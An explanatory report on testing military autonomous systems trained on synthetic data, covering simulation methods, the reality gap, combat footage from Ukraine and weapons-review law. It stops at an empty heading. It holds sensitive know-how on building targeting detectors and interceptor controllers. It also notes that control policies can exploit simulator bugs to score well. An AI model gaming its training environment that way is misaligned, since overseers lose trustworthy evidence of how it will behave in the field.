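# Validating military autonomous systems trained on synthetic data before deployment

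## What synthetic training data is and why systems trained on it need separate proof

A military autonomous system is a machine or program that does part of a military task without a person directing each step. The best-known kind is weapons that search for targets, but reconnaissance software, drones that navigate by themselves and programs that run supply chains also count. Researchers are trying out artificial images for uses that include detecting ships, aircraft, drones and vehicles, and video surveillance of perimeters, according to *Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces* (2025). In a 2025 submission to the United Nations on military AI, UNIDIR, the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, adds logistics and predictive maintenance (forecasting when equipment will need repair).

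Many military autonomous systems learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Defence organisations are short of data that sensors recorded in the real world, so they supplement it with synthetic data, which is generated artificially. Doing well on synthetic data does not prove that a system can handle real conditions, such as a muddy road. That requires separate evidence before the system goes into service.

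### How the systems learn

Take a detector, a program that finds vehicles in pictures from a drone. Its developers collect images and give each one a label: a box around every vehicle and the name of its type. The detector itself is a neural network, in effect a very large formula with millions of adjustable numbers. Training software feeds in an image, measures how far the output lies from the label, and shifts the numbers slightly so that the error shrinks. Over many images, it looks for the settings $\theta$ that make the average error as small as possible:

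$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is an image, $y_i$ its label, $f_\theta(x_i)$ the detector's output and $\ell$ the penalty for a mismatch. The formula doesn't refer to vehicles, so the detector can learn any pattern that lowers the average penalty, whether it is the shape of a turret or an accidental feature of how someone produced the images.

A control system, such as the software that flies a drone, usually learns by trial and error in a simulator. At each step it receives simulated sensor readings and chooses an action. The simulator then works out what happens next and returns a reward, perhaps points for progress towards a waypoint and a penalty for a collision. The rule that turns readings into actions is the policy, and training adjusts it towards choices that led to more reward. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap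 in Robotics*, a survey of learning in simulation, write the quantity to be maximised as the expected discounted return:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}R_t\Big]$$

$R_t$ is the reward at step $t$ under policy $\pi$, and $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Modern simulators run thousands of robots at once, and simulated crashes don't damage any hardware. The method can work. According to the survey, it played a key role in drone-racing controllers that beat human champions.

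Developers divide their data by purpose. Training data sets the adjustable numbers. Tuning data serves for choosing between versions, for instance how large the network should be or how confident it must be before it reports a vehicle. Test data gives the final mark. A team that compares fifty versions on one set of images and keeps the best has fitted its choice to those images, and the winning score will flatter the system. This is why the final test needs a held-out real test set: real data that nobody has used in training, in tuning or in building the simulator. (Machine-learning papers often call tuning data the "validation set". The name is unlucky, because validation in engineering means something else entirely: checking that a thing is good enough for its intended use.)

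### What counts as synthetic, and why defence wants it

Synthetic data comes from a simulation or a generative model instead of a real-world sensor. To get images of tanks, for example, a developer might render a 3D model in a game engine or use an image generator. *Exploring Synthetic Data for Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (Deng, 2023), a UNIDIR primer for diplomats, classifies synthetic data by whether it comes from real data, the developer's own knowledge, or both. Its example of data from the developer's knowledge is a simulation of how dice of different weights would fall, which requires physics but no recorded throws.

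Finished datasets can also be classified by how they combine real and artificial data. *Governance Implications of Synthetic Data in the Context of International Security* (Mantellassi, 2024) calls a dataset fully synthetic if all of it is artificial, partially synthetic if artificial data has replaced a small portion of a real dataset, and hybrid if it blends real data with fully synthetic data. A dataset containing only rendered images of tanks is fully synthetic, and adding a few hundred photographs of real tanks makes it hybrid. Evaluators need to know which type was used because any real photograph included in the dataset or used to train the image generator cannot be in the held-out test set of real images.

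The most obvious reason to make synthetic data is that real data is scarce. According to *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain* (2026), military datasets are often small and sensitive because the scenes show rare events, restricted assets or controlled equipment, and public sources offer little variety. Operational systems do not make up the shortage. Deng points out that they fly to carry out missions, not to collect data, so a drone that operates at high altitude brings back steep views that may be nearly useless for training one that flies low. He also describes an experiment at the US Army Research Laboratory in which a classifier trained on ground-level pictures did badly on views from directly overhead and improved as the angle became shallower. The classifier needed more steep aerial images, which a simulator can supply on request,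 at any angle and in any light, while collecting real ones requires scheduling aircraft.

Labelling real data also costs money. In a 2020 survey of US defence staff that Deng cites, only 32 per cent of civilians and 13 per cent of active-duty personnel said their agency had the systems in place to label data effectively. Labels for a rendered scene cost almost nothing, because the program that placed a vehicle in the scene already has its position. Secrecy is another obstacle, since even allies do not readily share sensitive recordings. Synthetic data might be easier to share, but a generator trained on classified photographs may still reveal them. Deng warns that diffusion models, now the standard image generators, protect the privacy of their training images less well than older types do.

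According to the primer, synthetic data can also carry over or amplify the biases of its source data, and too much of it can make a system fit the artificial examples so closely that it performs worse on anything else. An adversary could also insert corrupted samples into a synthetic set, though Deng thinks this is less likely than with real data gathered in distant or uncontrolled places. In 2023 he described military use as mostly experimental. A year later Mantellassi called synthetic data increasingly common in the military domain.

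Whether synthetic data helps depends largely on how developers use it. *Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces* reports two comparisons in which models trained on images from the generator Stable Diffusion did worse than models trained on real ones, and advises great caution. *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain* cites clear gains in detection when synthetic samples supplement real data. These findings are compatible because replacing real images is harder than adding to them, but neither lets a developer assume that a particular synthetic dataset has worked as intended.

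### The reality gap

The reality gap is the set of differences between synthetic data and the world that make a system perform worse in the field than in simulation. Aljalbout and colleagues keep the cause apart from the effect. They reserve "reality gap" for the difference between the two environments, and call the resulting change in a given policy's performance the performance gap:

$$G_{\text{perf}}=\big|J_{\text{sim}}(\pi)-J_{\text{real}}(\pi)\big|$$

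The separation is useful because a larger difference between the simulator and the real world does not always do more harm. A crude simulator may do no harm if the policy copes with the differences, while a tiny difference can do a lot of harm if the system has come to depend on it. According to the survey, a perfect copy of the world is neither achievable nor necessary.

An experiment with images of groceries shows how that happens. To train a detector without labelling thousands of photographs, Dwibedi, Misra and Hebert (2017), in *Cut, Paste and Learn*, cut objects such as a cereal box out of their original images and pasted them onto photographs of indoor scenes, so that the position of each object was already known. Pasting leaves faint artefacts along the border of each object. People hardly notice them, but because they appear around every object and nowhere else, the detector learned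 to rely on them and learned less about what the objects looked like.

The researchers then tested the detector on real kitchen photographs that had not been used to make the images or train the detector. With plain pasting, it reached a mean average precision of 65.9 (a score out of 100 that rewards finding objects and penalises false alarms). Next, they made several versions of each scene, changing only how the border blended into the background. This stopped the border from being a useful clue to the right answer, and the score rose to 73.7. Better-looking borders alone did not guarantee an improvement. Poisson blending, which smooths edges and varies the lighting, gave a score of 58.4 when used alone, lower than plain pasting.

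A rendered vehicle can have the same fault. Its outline may be cleaner than any that a real camera captures through haze, vibration and a dirty lens. A detector may then learn to look for the crisp edge rather than the tank the developer sees in the picture. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026), a review by Dutch and Swedish defence researchers, suggests such shortcuts as one possible explanation for why even a few real images in the training set often improve a detector so much, but leaves the question open.

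Edges are an example of what *Physical AI* (2026) calls an observation gap, a fault in what the sensor appears to report. A dynamics gap means the simulated physics is wrong. Aljalbout and colleagues give the example of batteries. Simulators rarely model the drop in voltage under load, so a real motor can deliver less force than the simulated one just when the system needs the most. A distribution gap means that training left out situations the machine will meet. An objective gap means that the simulator counts something as a success that would fail in reality, such as a part pushed to the correct depth in a fixture that would not hold it. The remedies differ, so developers have to find out which gap they have before changing anything. Any of these gaps gets worse in a system that acts on its own observations, because a small error changes what the system sees next.

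### Why a high score on synthetic test data says little

If Dwibedi and colleagues had tested their first detector on more pasted images, every test object would have had the same telltale border. The detector could have scored very well even if it had learned little about what cereal boxes look like, and nobody would have had a reason to try blending.

Let $P_{\text{syn}}$ be the distribution of data the generator produces and $P_{\text{real}}$ the distribution the system will meet in the field. A test on fresh images from the generator estimates performance on $P_{\text{syn}}$, but the decision to deploy depends on performance on $P_{\text{real}}$. A million more synthetic test images would make the estimate very precise without showing how far it is from performance on $P_{\text{real}}$. Even if the detector has never seen the test images, they contain the same generator errors as the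 training images. Using a different generator for the test can expose artefacts peculiar to the first, but not things that both leave out.

The problem is, if anything, worse for control systems. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a policy can perform superbly in simulation by exploiting the simulator's modelling errors and odd corner cases. Training searches for behaviour that increases reward, so it tends to find bugs that do so. A test in the same simulator will contain the same bugs, so the policy will score well again.

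Synthetic tests are still useful. Hofmeijer and colleagues recommend them as a way to isolate the effect of one condition, since a tester can add fog to a scene, change nothing else, and see how detection changes. Synthetic scenes can also cover rare situations that real test sets hardly contain. Some of the work Hofmeijer and colleagues review suggests that simulated tests reproduce many of the trends found in real ones, but they add that such conclusions are only as valid as the simulation is representative and faithful. That has to be established with evidence from outside the simulation. Testers therefore still have to confirm a pass in simulated fog with real data, though a failure is worth investigating at once.

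Deng argues in the primer that synthetic data creates no new kinds of risk, only more ways for familiar ones to arise. In a sense he is right, since a team that trains and tests on one week of footage from one firing range has a mild form of the same problem. But real footage contains dust, glare and passing animals that nobody had to think of. A rendered scene contains only what somebody put into it, and a generated scene reflects what the model learned from its own training images. The difference may be one of degree, but it is large enough to determine what evidence a tester should accept. Deng also notes that people generally trust synthetic data less, and that this distrust could be an opportunity to set up better checks.

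### Verification, validation and accreditation

Someone has to check a simulator's faithfulness, and someone has to approve its use. The US Department of Defense has separate terms for these tasks. Instruction 5000.61 (DoD, 2024) defines verification as determining whether a model or simulation, with its data, accurately represents the developer's description and specifications. Validation is determining how accurately it represents the real world "from the perspective of the specific intended use". Accreditation is the official certification that it is acceptable for a specific purpose.

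Engineers might verify a simulator that produces infrared images of trucks at night by checking that its code reduces the heat signal with distance exactly as the design document specifies. The formula in that document may still be wrong for humid air, and verification will not reveal the error. To validate the simulator, they compare its images with recordings of real trucks at the ranges and in the weather that matter for the planned use. An authorized official then accredits it for a particular use, such as training a truck detector for desert conditions. That approval does not cover jungle conditions or testing a missile seeker.

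The instruction applies these terms to simulations and their data. Verification and validation apply equally well to the autonomous system itself, but passing them for one does not establish that the other would pass. For example, a detector trained in a properly accredited simulator can still perform poorly.

### Reliability and predictability

Reliability is the probability that a system performs its task without failure under stated conditions. Predictability is how well people can foresee what it will do, including in conditions outside its training. *The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a UNIDIR study of military AI, expresses the everyday idea that AI should "do what we expect it to do", and for intelligible reasons.

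A system can be reliable without being predictable. For example, a supply drone that reaches its drop point in 995 of 1,000 trials has a good record for a delivery service. But the drone chooses its own route, and a slight change in the wind can send it around the other side of a hill, over a village or across the path of a helicopter. Its engineers cannot predict which route it will take or say what the five failures had in common. A camera that fails whenever it rains is predictable but unreliable, and in some ways easier to manage, since a commander can check the forecast.

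The distinction matters legally for weapons. The Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* asks whether acceptable test results are enough to justify using an AI system in attacks when nobody can explain its outcomes, or whether that opacity makes the system legally unacceptable.

Training on synthetic data makes it more important to know which conditions a reliability figure covers. A detector that relies on crisp outlines could pass a long series of real trials in clear weather, and its reliability figure would be correct for those conditions but would not show that the detector might fail in mist. A reliability claim is therefore meaningful only when paired with its operating conditions: the stated range of places, weather, light, targets, sensors and enemy action in which the system is approved for use.

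## How defence organisations make and use synthetic data

Developers make synthetic data for military systems in four main ways. They render 3D models in a game engine, calculate what a radar or infrared sensor would record, produce images with a generative model, or train a control system in a simulation. Many projects combine these methods. Testers need to know which ones the developers used, because each leaves out different things, and testers should check first for faults caused by those omissions.

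### Rendering 3D models

A developer making images of an armoured vehicle starts with a mesh, a model of the vehicle's surface built from small flat faces. The developer gives each face a colour and a material, puts the mesh into a scene with ground, sky and light, and places a virtual camera. Rendering software produces the image, and a script changes the settings and repeats the process as often as needed. *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain*, by researchers at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, used 2,250 images from such a script, 150 for each of 15 vehicle types. The script varied the viewpoint, distance and surface texture, and the vehicle's tilt, rotation and configuration.

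The script can also write the labels, by projecting every corner of the mesh onto the image. A corner at $(X,Y,Z)$, measured from the camera with $Z$ pointing forwards, appears at this distance from the centre of the image:

$$u=f\,\frac{X}{Z},\qquad v=f\,\frac{Y}{Z}$$

Here $f$ is the focal length in pixels. The vehicle's box is the smallest rectangle that contains all the projected corners. Nobody has to judge where the vehicle ends, but the script needs an extra check for vehicles behind a wall, or it will draw boxes around vehicles the camera cannot see. The same geometry yields labels that a person could hardly draw by hand. In *FlyAwareV2* (2025), a civilian dataset of city scenes viewed from a drone, the rendering engine supplied the distance to every visible point, and the labels sort the scene into 28 classes.

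The mesh is often the weak point. Developers tend to download free models from the internet and use one for each vehicle type. A single clean mesh does not capture how stowed gear, missing side skirts and battle damage make real T-72 tanks look different from one another, so a detector may learn the fittings of one downloaded model as if they defined the type. Surfaces also cause problems. Hofmeijer and colleagues cite work that found synthetic images vary less than real ones in fine detail, probably because their textures are less varied. A detector trained only on smooth paint can struggle with mud and netting.

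According to Hofmeijer and colleagues, several studies found that adding variation to synthetic data often helps more than adding realism. Some developers therefore use domain randomisation, varying light, texture, background and pose far beyond what is plausible in the hope that the real world will fall somewhere inside the range. In *Improving Object Detection by Modifying Synthetic Data with Explainable AI*, a joint effort of the Alan Turing Institute and the US Army Research Laboratory, Mital, Malzard and colleagues (2024) worked out which parts of a vehicle led their detector to the right or the wrong answer. They then edited the meshes, making some parts more lifelike and others less so. Both kinds of edit reduced confusion between vehicle types, so a buyer can't judge a rendered dataset by how real it looks.

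Compositing, the cut-and-paste method used in the grocery experiment, is similar to rendering but costs less. *Midair Refueling for Naval Jets, No Pilot Necessary* (Tucker, 2026) describes a University of Maryland project on refuelling uncrewed naval aircraft. The aircraft has to find the drogue, a funnel about 60 centimetres wide at the end of the tanker's hose. Donald Costello, who leads the work, puts the cost of collecting data in the air at $45,000 per flight hour and says training may take 50,000 images. His team photographed a drogue with a rig of 300 cameras, superimposed it on video from a flight test and added different light, cloud and weather. Lockheed Martin paid for the study, which showed that the approach is feasible but did not refuel an aircraft. Such composites are also limited by their background video, because the tanker and hose move only as they did on the recorded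 flight, whatever weather the team adds.

### Simulating radar and infrared sensors

Game engines calculate visible light, but radar images need different physics, especially those from synthetic aperture radar (SAR). In SAR, a moving aircraft or satellite sends out pulses and combines the echoes into a picture. It works at night and through cloud, but a vehicle's echo changes sharply with the viewing angle. A classifier therefore needs examples from all around the vehicle, and few armies can collect enough of these for an enemy's tanks.

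*Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (Camus, Monteux and colleagues, 2026) describes how the French company Scalian DS makes synthetic radar images for training automatic target recognition (ATR) models, with funding from the French defence ministry. The simulator, Salsa, sends rays towards a mesh of the vehicle and follows them as they bounce. At the last surface, it computes the reflected field from the material and the polarisation of the wave, and adds the result to an image grid. This produces an image without noise or blur. A second step adds the imperfections of a particular radar, such as its limited resolution and thermal noise. With ten vehicles, three downward angles and a view every half degree around the vehicle, the team generated $10\times3\times720=21{,}600$ images in about seven minutes on one graphics card.

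Salsa's fast mode saves time by using only the antenna position at the middle of the flight path, whereas a real radar collects hundreds or thousands of pulses along the path. It therefore misses effects that build up during the pass, such as gradual shadowing and defocusing. Simulators that solve the full electromagnetic equations are too slow for datasets of this size. They also need 3D models that match the real vehicle, which developers rarely have.

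The French team measured how classifier accuracy depends on simulating the radar waves that bounce between a vehicle and the ground, which change the vehicle's echo. It made versions of its dataset that differed only in how they treated these bounces, trained classifiers on each, and tested them on MSTAR, a public collection of real SAR images. Classifiers trained without the bounces were about 8.5 percentage points less accurate than those trained with the best simulated ground. Those trained with perfectly flat ground were 7 points less accurate than the best, apparently because flat ground reflects too neatly. Accuracy also varied by about 4 points among the rough grounds.

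The ground that performed best in this test isn't necessarily the best choice for other sites. As far as the researchers know, all the MSTAR vehicles stood in the same field, which gave an advantage to whichever simulated surface resembled it. Training on a mix of all nine rough grounds worked as well as training on the best single one, so a developer who doesn't know where enemy vehicles will be parked can use the mix.

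Two simulators can also be wrong in different places. Camus, Houssay and colleagues (2025), in *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data*, compared Salsa with MOCEM, which Scalian DS has developed for the ministry for more than twenty years. MOCEM searches the mesh for a fixed catalogue of shapes that usually dominate an echo, such as flat plates and corners, and computes each with a formula. It misses none of the small parts but leaves out echoes that the catalogue doesn't cover. Salsa follows any path, up to five bounces in this study, but widely spaced rays can miss details. In simulations of a BMP-2 infantry vehicle, MOCEM came closer to the real image in some areas and Salsa in others. A classifier trained on one simulator may learn that simulator's selection of bright points as the vehicle's signature, so the team trained on both. *Soft Segmented Randomization*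 (2024) adds another cause of error, background clutter that differs from the real ground.

Infrared simulation has to account for heat. The steps in *A Comprehensive Survey on Synthetic Infrared Image synthesis* (2024) include building a 3D scene, working out how much radiation the objects emit, passing it through a model of the atmosphere and then through a model of the sensor. At a given wavelength, the radiation that reaches the camera from a surface is roughly:

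$$L=\tau\big[\varepsilon B(T)+(1-\varepsilon)L_{\text{env}}\big]+L_{\text{path}}$$

A perfect emitter at temperature $T$ would give off $B(T)$, and the surface gives off a fraction $\varepsilon$ of that. The surface also reflects some radiation from its surroundings, $L_{\text{env}}$. The air lets through a fraction $\tau$ of the total and adds its own radiation, $L_{\text{path}}$. The temperature is usually the hardest of these quantities to determine, because it depends on how long the engine has run, how long the sun has shone on the armour and how strong the wind is.

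Developers can avoid this calculation by imitating the look of infrared images. Mital and colleagues set the emission and reflectance of each mesh face by hand in Unity, a game engine, until the vehicles had roughly the same pixel values as in real recordings. They then blurred the images to mimic diffraction. They used only night scenes, because sunlight would have complicated the rendering. The method is reasonable as a proof of concept, which is how the team presents it. But the vehicles in the recordings were being driven, so their engines were hot. A detector trained on copies of them may learn that a tank has a hot engine, and then miss one that has been parked long enough to cool.

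### Generating images with diffusion models

A diffusion model can generate images without a mesh or scene. It is trained on many pictures to remove noise from an image. To make a new image, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, guided by a text prompt. A general-purpose model can produce a convincing armoured vehicle, but it was trained on few military scenes and doesn't reliably produce a particular type.

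The TNO researchers therefore adapted a model called FLUX to each of their 15 vehicle types, using only 8 or 24 photographs per type. They left the original weights alone and trained a small addition to them, a technique called low-rank adaptation. If $W$ is a matrix of weights in the model, the adapted version is:

$$W'=W+BA$$

The two thin matrices $B$ and $A$ share an inner dimension of 32, so training adjusts far fewer numbers than $W$ contains. A language model then wrote new scene descriptions, and FLUX generated 150 images per vehicle type from them.

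Without a mesh, there is no exact position to copy into a label, so the team had a second model find the "military vehicle" in each picture and kept the most confident box. They took the vehicle's name from the adaptation that had produced the image. On inspection, the boxes fitted well, but keeping only one per picture is risky when a scene contains more than one vehicle. At least one prompt also included a passing support truck, and a detector that trains on an unlabelled truck learns to treat it as background. The vehicle's name can also be misleading, because an image meant to show a Leopard is labelled Leopard even if FLUX draws the wrong turret.

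Prompts gave good control over weather and surroundings but poor control over geometry. When the researchers asked for a partly hidden vehicle seen from a front three-quarter angle, FLUX often generated one seen from the front or slightly to one side. A detector trained on many such pictures will have seen few vehicles from behind. The team fixed this by constraining the images with outlines extracted from its Blender renderings, but that brought back the need for 3D models. It also left the vehicle sharper than its background in some pictures, much like the borders in the grocery experiment. The researchers saw no harm from this with large, close vehicles but think it could matter for small or distant ones.

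Synthetic thermal images can misrepresent the contrast between a target and its background. *Training with synthetic data for drone detection in thermal imagery* (2026) describes 20,000 scenes, made by generating backgrounds that look like infrared images, converting them to grey and adding drones in Blender. The researchers made the drone glow more strongly against darker backgrounds so that it would stand out. A real drone's brightness does not adjust in this way. A small electric drone can be almost as bright as the cloud behind it, and the scenes give a detector little training on that case. The grey levels also imitate the look of thermal images and were not calculated from temperatures.

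Some developers use generative models to alter simulated images to look more real. Camus and colleagues report promising results with radar, but the method must be trained on real measurements. An earlier study by some of the same researchers found that it did not work on vehicle types absent from its training data, so it cannot be used for a new enemy vehicle, where developers would want it most.

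### Simulated worlds for control systems

Unlike a detector, which can learn from a set of images, a control system needs an environment that responds to its actions. Its developers have to specify how the vehicle moves, what data its sensors produce and how often, how opponents behave, what earns a reward, and when an exercise ends. The trained policy can come to depend on any of these details.

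*Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a policy trained in simulation to fly an aircraft into a target. The simulation stopped when the aircraft reached the target, so training gave the policy no reason to behave sensibly after a hit. This mattered in the real flights, which used a virtual target, a set of coordinates with no aircraft attached. The researchers chose a virtual target because with a real one they could not tell whether a miss came from the controller or from the camera that had to find the target. The interceptor flew through the virtual target and kept going, and in three of six flights against a stationary target it then made an aggressive manoeuvre to get the target back in view.

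The same project had trouble with timing. The policy had trained with 40 to 50 readings per second, but earlier flight tests delivered only 10 to 20. The policy also swung the rudder back and forth heavily in simulation. The researchers count the transfer as a success for the controller, and it was, in the sense that the aircraft behaved as it had in simulation, including the heavy rudder movement.

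Demonstrations like this often replace the hardest part of the task with something easier. In *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a real quadcopter trained in simulation chased and caught a virtual opponent without any retraining. The test took place in an indoor arena measuring 8 by 8 by 5 metres, where a motion-capture system supplied the quadcopter's position 200 times a second. The result is good evidence about the simulated flight physics, but it doesn't show that the drone could find and follow an enemy with its own camera in a crosswind.

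*BVR Sim* (2026), an air-combat simulator, shows how much a policy can depend on the physics of one aircraft. The researchers trained a policy on a simulated F-16 and had it fly four other simulated aircraft, for 960 fights each. It won 45.5 per cent of the fights when the low-level controller, which turns the policy's commands into movements of the control surfaces, suited the aircraft, but only 13.2 per cent when every aircraft used the F-16's controller settings. The opponent followed fixed rules throughout, so even the higher figure is little evidence of how the policy would do against a pilot who adapts. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a related limit in its simulated sensors, whose ranges were not operationally representative.

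Defence bodies also move trained policies from one simulator to another. In *Towards Human Engagement with Realistic AI Combat Pilots*, a collaboration with the Swiss defence research agency armasuisse, Selmonaj and Schneider (2025) trained simulated fighter pilots in their own environment and then connected them to VR-Forces, a widely used military simulator. People can fly with or against the simulated pilots there. As with a second image generator, this can expose quirks of the first simulator but not faults common to both. Finding those requires flying a real aircraft, as the US did with the X-62A, a modified F-16.

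### Documented use and company claims

Most of the published evidence comes from laboratories. The French ministry has the longest record in this area, and Dutch and US Army researchers have published their methods along with tests on real images. The work extends beyond cameras and radar. Heslinga (2024) describes TNO experiments that inserted simulated objects into real sonar images, and others that varied how realistically things move in a simulator for mission planning. Companies have published work too. Berndt, Christensen and Jochumsen (2026), in *Generating Synthetic Image Data with Blender to Address Data Scarcity*, combined rendered vehicles with a limited number of real images. Berndt, who works for the defence software company Systematic, says in *Teaching AI to Spot Vehicles When Real Data Is Scarce* that the team learned when synthetic images help.

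These studies show that defence organisations make synthetic data and train experimental models on it, but not that any weapon in service depends on it. Armed forces rarely disclose what data they trained a system on, and when they do, the data may be real. According to ExecutiveGov's *Army C5ISR Center Tests Aided Target Recognition for Drones*, the US Army trains its target-recognition software on imagery of relevant targets from a range of environments. The Army has tried the software with an operational unit and plans a live flight test in Arizona.

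Contractors make larger claims. BAE Systems says in *What they never told you about autonomy* (2026) that it uses a simulated battlefield called OdySSEy to generate training data for military AI. A maritime counterpart, MIMESIS, models weather, the seabed and underwater sound. BAE Systems gives no evaluation of any system trained in either. The article is more useful on what can go wrong, for example when a route looks safe only because the simulated air defences are too simple, or when tactics work only against a naive enemy. Teledyne FLIR, a maker of infrared cameras, says its AIMMGen software produces millions of labelled images in days, according to Defense Advancement. The claim comes without a published evaluation and covers only how fast the images are produced, not whether they are useful.

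Official claims about synthetic data can also be imprecise. *Synthetic Data* (Compton and Dretzka, 2025), written by a consultant and an official in the Pentagon's AI office, says synthetic datasets achieve up to 95 per cent accuracy relative to real ones "in specific applications". It doesn't name the applications, so readers can't tell whether the figure applies to finding a camouflaged gun.

### Combat footage from Ukraine

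Real combat data, whose scarcity is the usual argument for synthetic data, are becoming less scarce, at least for the war in Ukraine. In March 2026 Ukraine said it would let partner countries train AI models on its battlefield data, which its defence minister described as millions of frames from tens of thousands of combat flights, according to Dagens' *Ukraine shares secret battlefield data to “help make decisions on the battlefield”*. In September Britain became the first foreign government to get access to Avengers AI Labs, the platform on which Ukraine trains such models. Livingstone (2026), in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*, reports that the platform holds more than 5 million labelled frames, plus sensor data on millions of detected objects, including tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry and drones. The British defence ministry has invited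 up to a dozen companies to propose uses for the platform.

Ukraine anonymises the data and delays its release to protect its troops, and companies must work inside a secure environment from which they cannot download the dataset. A British evaluator who wants an independent test will need to arrange for part of the data to be held back before the companies start training on it. Because of the delay, the newest decoys and camouflage will be missing from the data at first.

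Hale (2026), in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used*, reported in June that a company called Enabled Intelligence planned to train drone AI on 500,000 hours of footage from the war. At one frame per second, that would be 1.8 billion pictures, about 360 times the number of labelled frames in the Avengers collection. But this comparison overstates the amount of useful training data, because raw footage has no labels and consecutive frames of the same truck are nearly identical. Mital and colleagues warn that if neighbouring frames end up in both the training and the test data, the score can be unrealistically high.

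Russia is building its own supply of training data. Its defence ministry says more than 40 organisations use its service for training AI on drone footage, according to *Russia Turns Battlefield Footage Into Fuel for Training Military AI* (2026), an article from the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

Footage of this kind shows what makers of synthetic data find hardest to invent: damaged vehicles, improvised armour, smoke, poor video links and soldiers trying not to be seen. Developers can also use it to improve synthetic data, as a source of real backgrounds for composites, photographs for adapting a diffusion model and recordings to compare a simulator against.

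It is much less useful for a system meant for use elsewhere. A detector for desert or Arctic operations still needs desert or Arctic data. The vehicles are those of the armies fighting in Ukraine, so a country worried about a different opponent will find few of that opponent's newer types. Livingstone also lists only military objects. To avoid false marks (civilian objects that the system labels as military), developers also need plenty of labelled examples of tractors, buses and ambulances.

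The sensors are limited as well. The Ukrainian outlet 24tv.ua, in *Британські автономні рої дронів готують до війни за допомогою бази даних*, says the Avengers images come from daylight and thermal cameras on drones. These images can't be used to train a SAR classifier, and they may not suit a thermal camera that works at another wavelength or flies much higher. Staged trials can fill some of this gap. In the trial described in the UK government's *Largest ever UK defence AI trial conducted across land sea and air*, British scientists and their partners spent five days at Portland Harbour recording visual, infrared and radar data from ships, vehicles and aircraft. The organisers of such a trial know which vehicle is in every picture, whereas someone labelling combat footage usually has to judge that from the image and may get it wrong.

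Control systems benefit least from recordings. A video shows what happened after a drone turned left, but training a policy by trial and error also requires data on what would have happened if the drone had turned right. Generating that data still takes a simulator, however much footage Ukraine releases.

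## What law and policy require, and how to turn it into test criteria

International law obliges states to check that their forces can use a new weapon lawfully, and national policies oblige them to test it. Neither sets an acceptable error rate or limits how much of the training data may be synthetic, so the testers, lawyers and commanders on a project have to turn these general duties into numerical criteria that a system can pass or fail.

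### Article 36 and the weapons review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires a legal examination called a weapons review. When a state party studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare, the state must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The United States has not joined the Protocol, but its long-standing policy and military regulations also require legal reviews, as Callahan (2025) notes in *The Practical Role of ‘Test and Evaluation’ in Military AI*.

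Article 36 prescribes neither a procedure nor a standard of proof. Each state decides who conducts the review, what evidence the reviewer sees and whether to publish anything.

The reviewer checks the weapon against treaties that ban particular types, such as blinding lasers, and against the general ban on weapons that cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering. Software that recognises vehicles rarely raises either problem. It is more likely to breach the ban on indiscriminate weapons, which are those that an attacker cannot direct at a specific military objective or whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the law requires.

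The reviewer must also consider how people will use the weapon in an attack. Under the rule of distinction, attackers may target combatants and military objectives but not civilians or civilian objects. The rules on precautions require whoever plans or decides on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, to choose means and methods that minimise harm to civilians, and to cancel the attack if the target turns out to be civilian. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage. Recognising a tank is therefore only part of deciding whether to attack it, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) also notes.

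These duties fall on people, so the reviewer has to judge whether people could fulfil them while using the weapon as intended. Often they could, within limits. A detector that confuses buses with troop carriers might be acceptable over an empty desert but not over a town. The limits the reviewer writes down become part of the system's operating conditions, and the tests have to cover them.

### Why a reviewer needs test results

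A reviewer can look up how widely an unguided shell's shots scatter around the aiming point, but a trained detector comes with no comparable table. Its specification describes what it should find but doesn't show whether it marks tanks or merely things with sharp outlines. The main way to find out is to check its results on real vehicles in the conditions of intended use.

Callahan wants reviewers to ask whether anyone can prove that a specific system, in a specific context, does its task in line with the law, rather than whether AI can be trustworthy in general. His example is a surveillance system watching a convoy of identical pickup trucks, of a kind that both civilians and irregular fighters drive in that region. He argues that good testing would have included thousands of similarly ambiguous scenes before anyone relied on the system.

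Callahan works for Scale AI, a company that runs AI evaluation projects, so he has an interest in more testing. His example is still a good one, but nobody can film thousands of ambiguous convoys and know who was in each truck, so most of the scenes would have to come from a simulator. The legal evidence would then depend on whether the simulator reproduces the details that distinguish a fighter's truck from a farmer's. If no such details are visible from the air, more testing will not enable the system to tell the trucks apart.

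*Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons*, an article on the ethics of developing such weapons, is more cautious about simulation. It argues that a state must rigorously test a weapon and review its legality before deploying it, and that simulated test data becomes a problem when the risks of deployment are especially high. In those cases, data from actual conditions is preferable. The article also describes today's AI systems as brittle, meaning that they may fail outside the circumstances they were built for, and operators may find it hard to notice. Since testing can't cover every circumstance, it suggests accepting some risk of failure and making sure that failures do no harm.

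The reviewer of a system trained on synthetic data should therefore ask for results broken down by condition, with a record of which test images were real. Otherwise, a high overall accuracy figure could come entirely from tests on images made by the same generator as the training data.

The legal reviewer should ask questions while the weapon is still under study, because Article 36 already applies then and changes are easier to make. If the reviewer asks in the first month how the system treats ambulances at night, the team can record real ones, but an answer requested a week before delivery will probably rest on rendered ambulances. Time may be short at the end, since the Pentagon now wants legal reviews of counter-drone weapons within 10 days of receiving the necessary information, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*.

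### Training data in the existing rules

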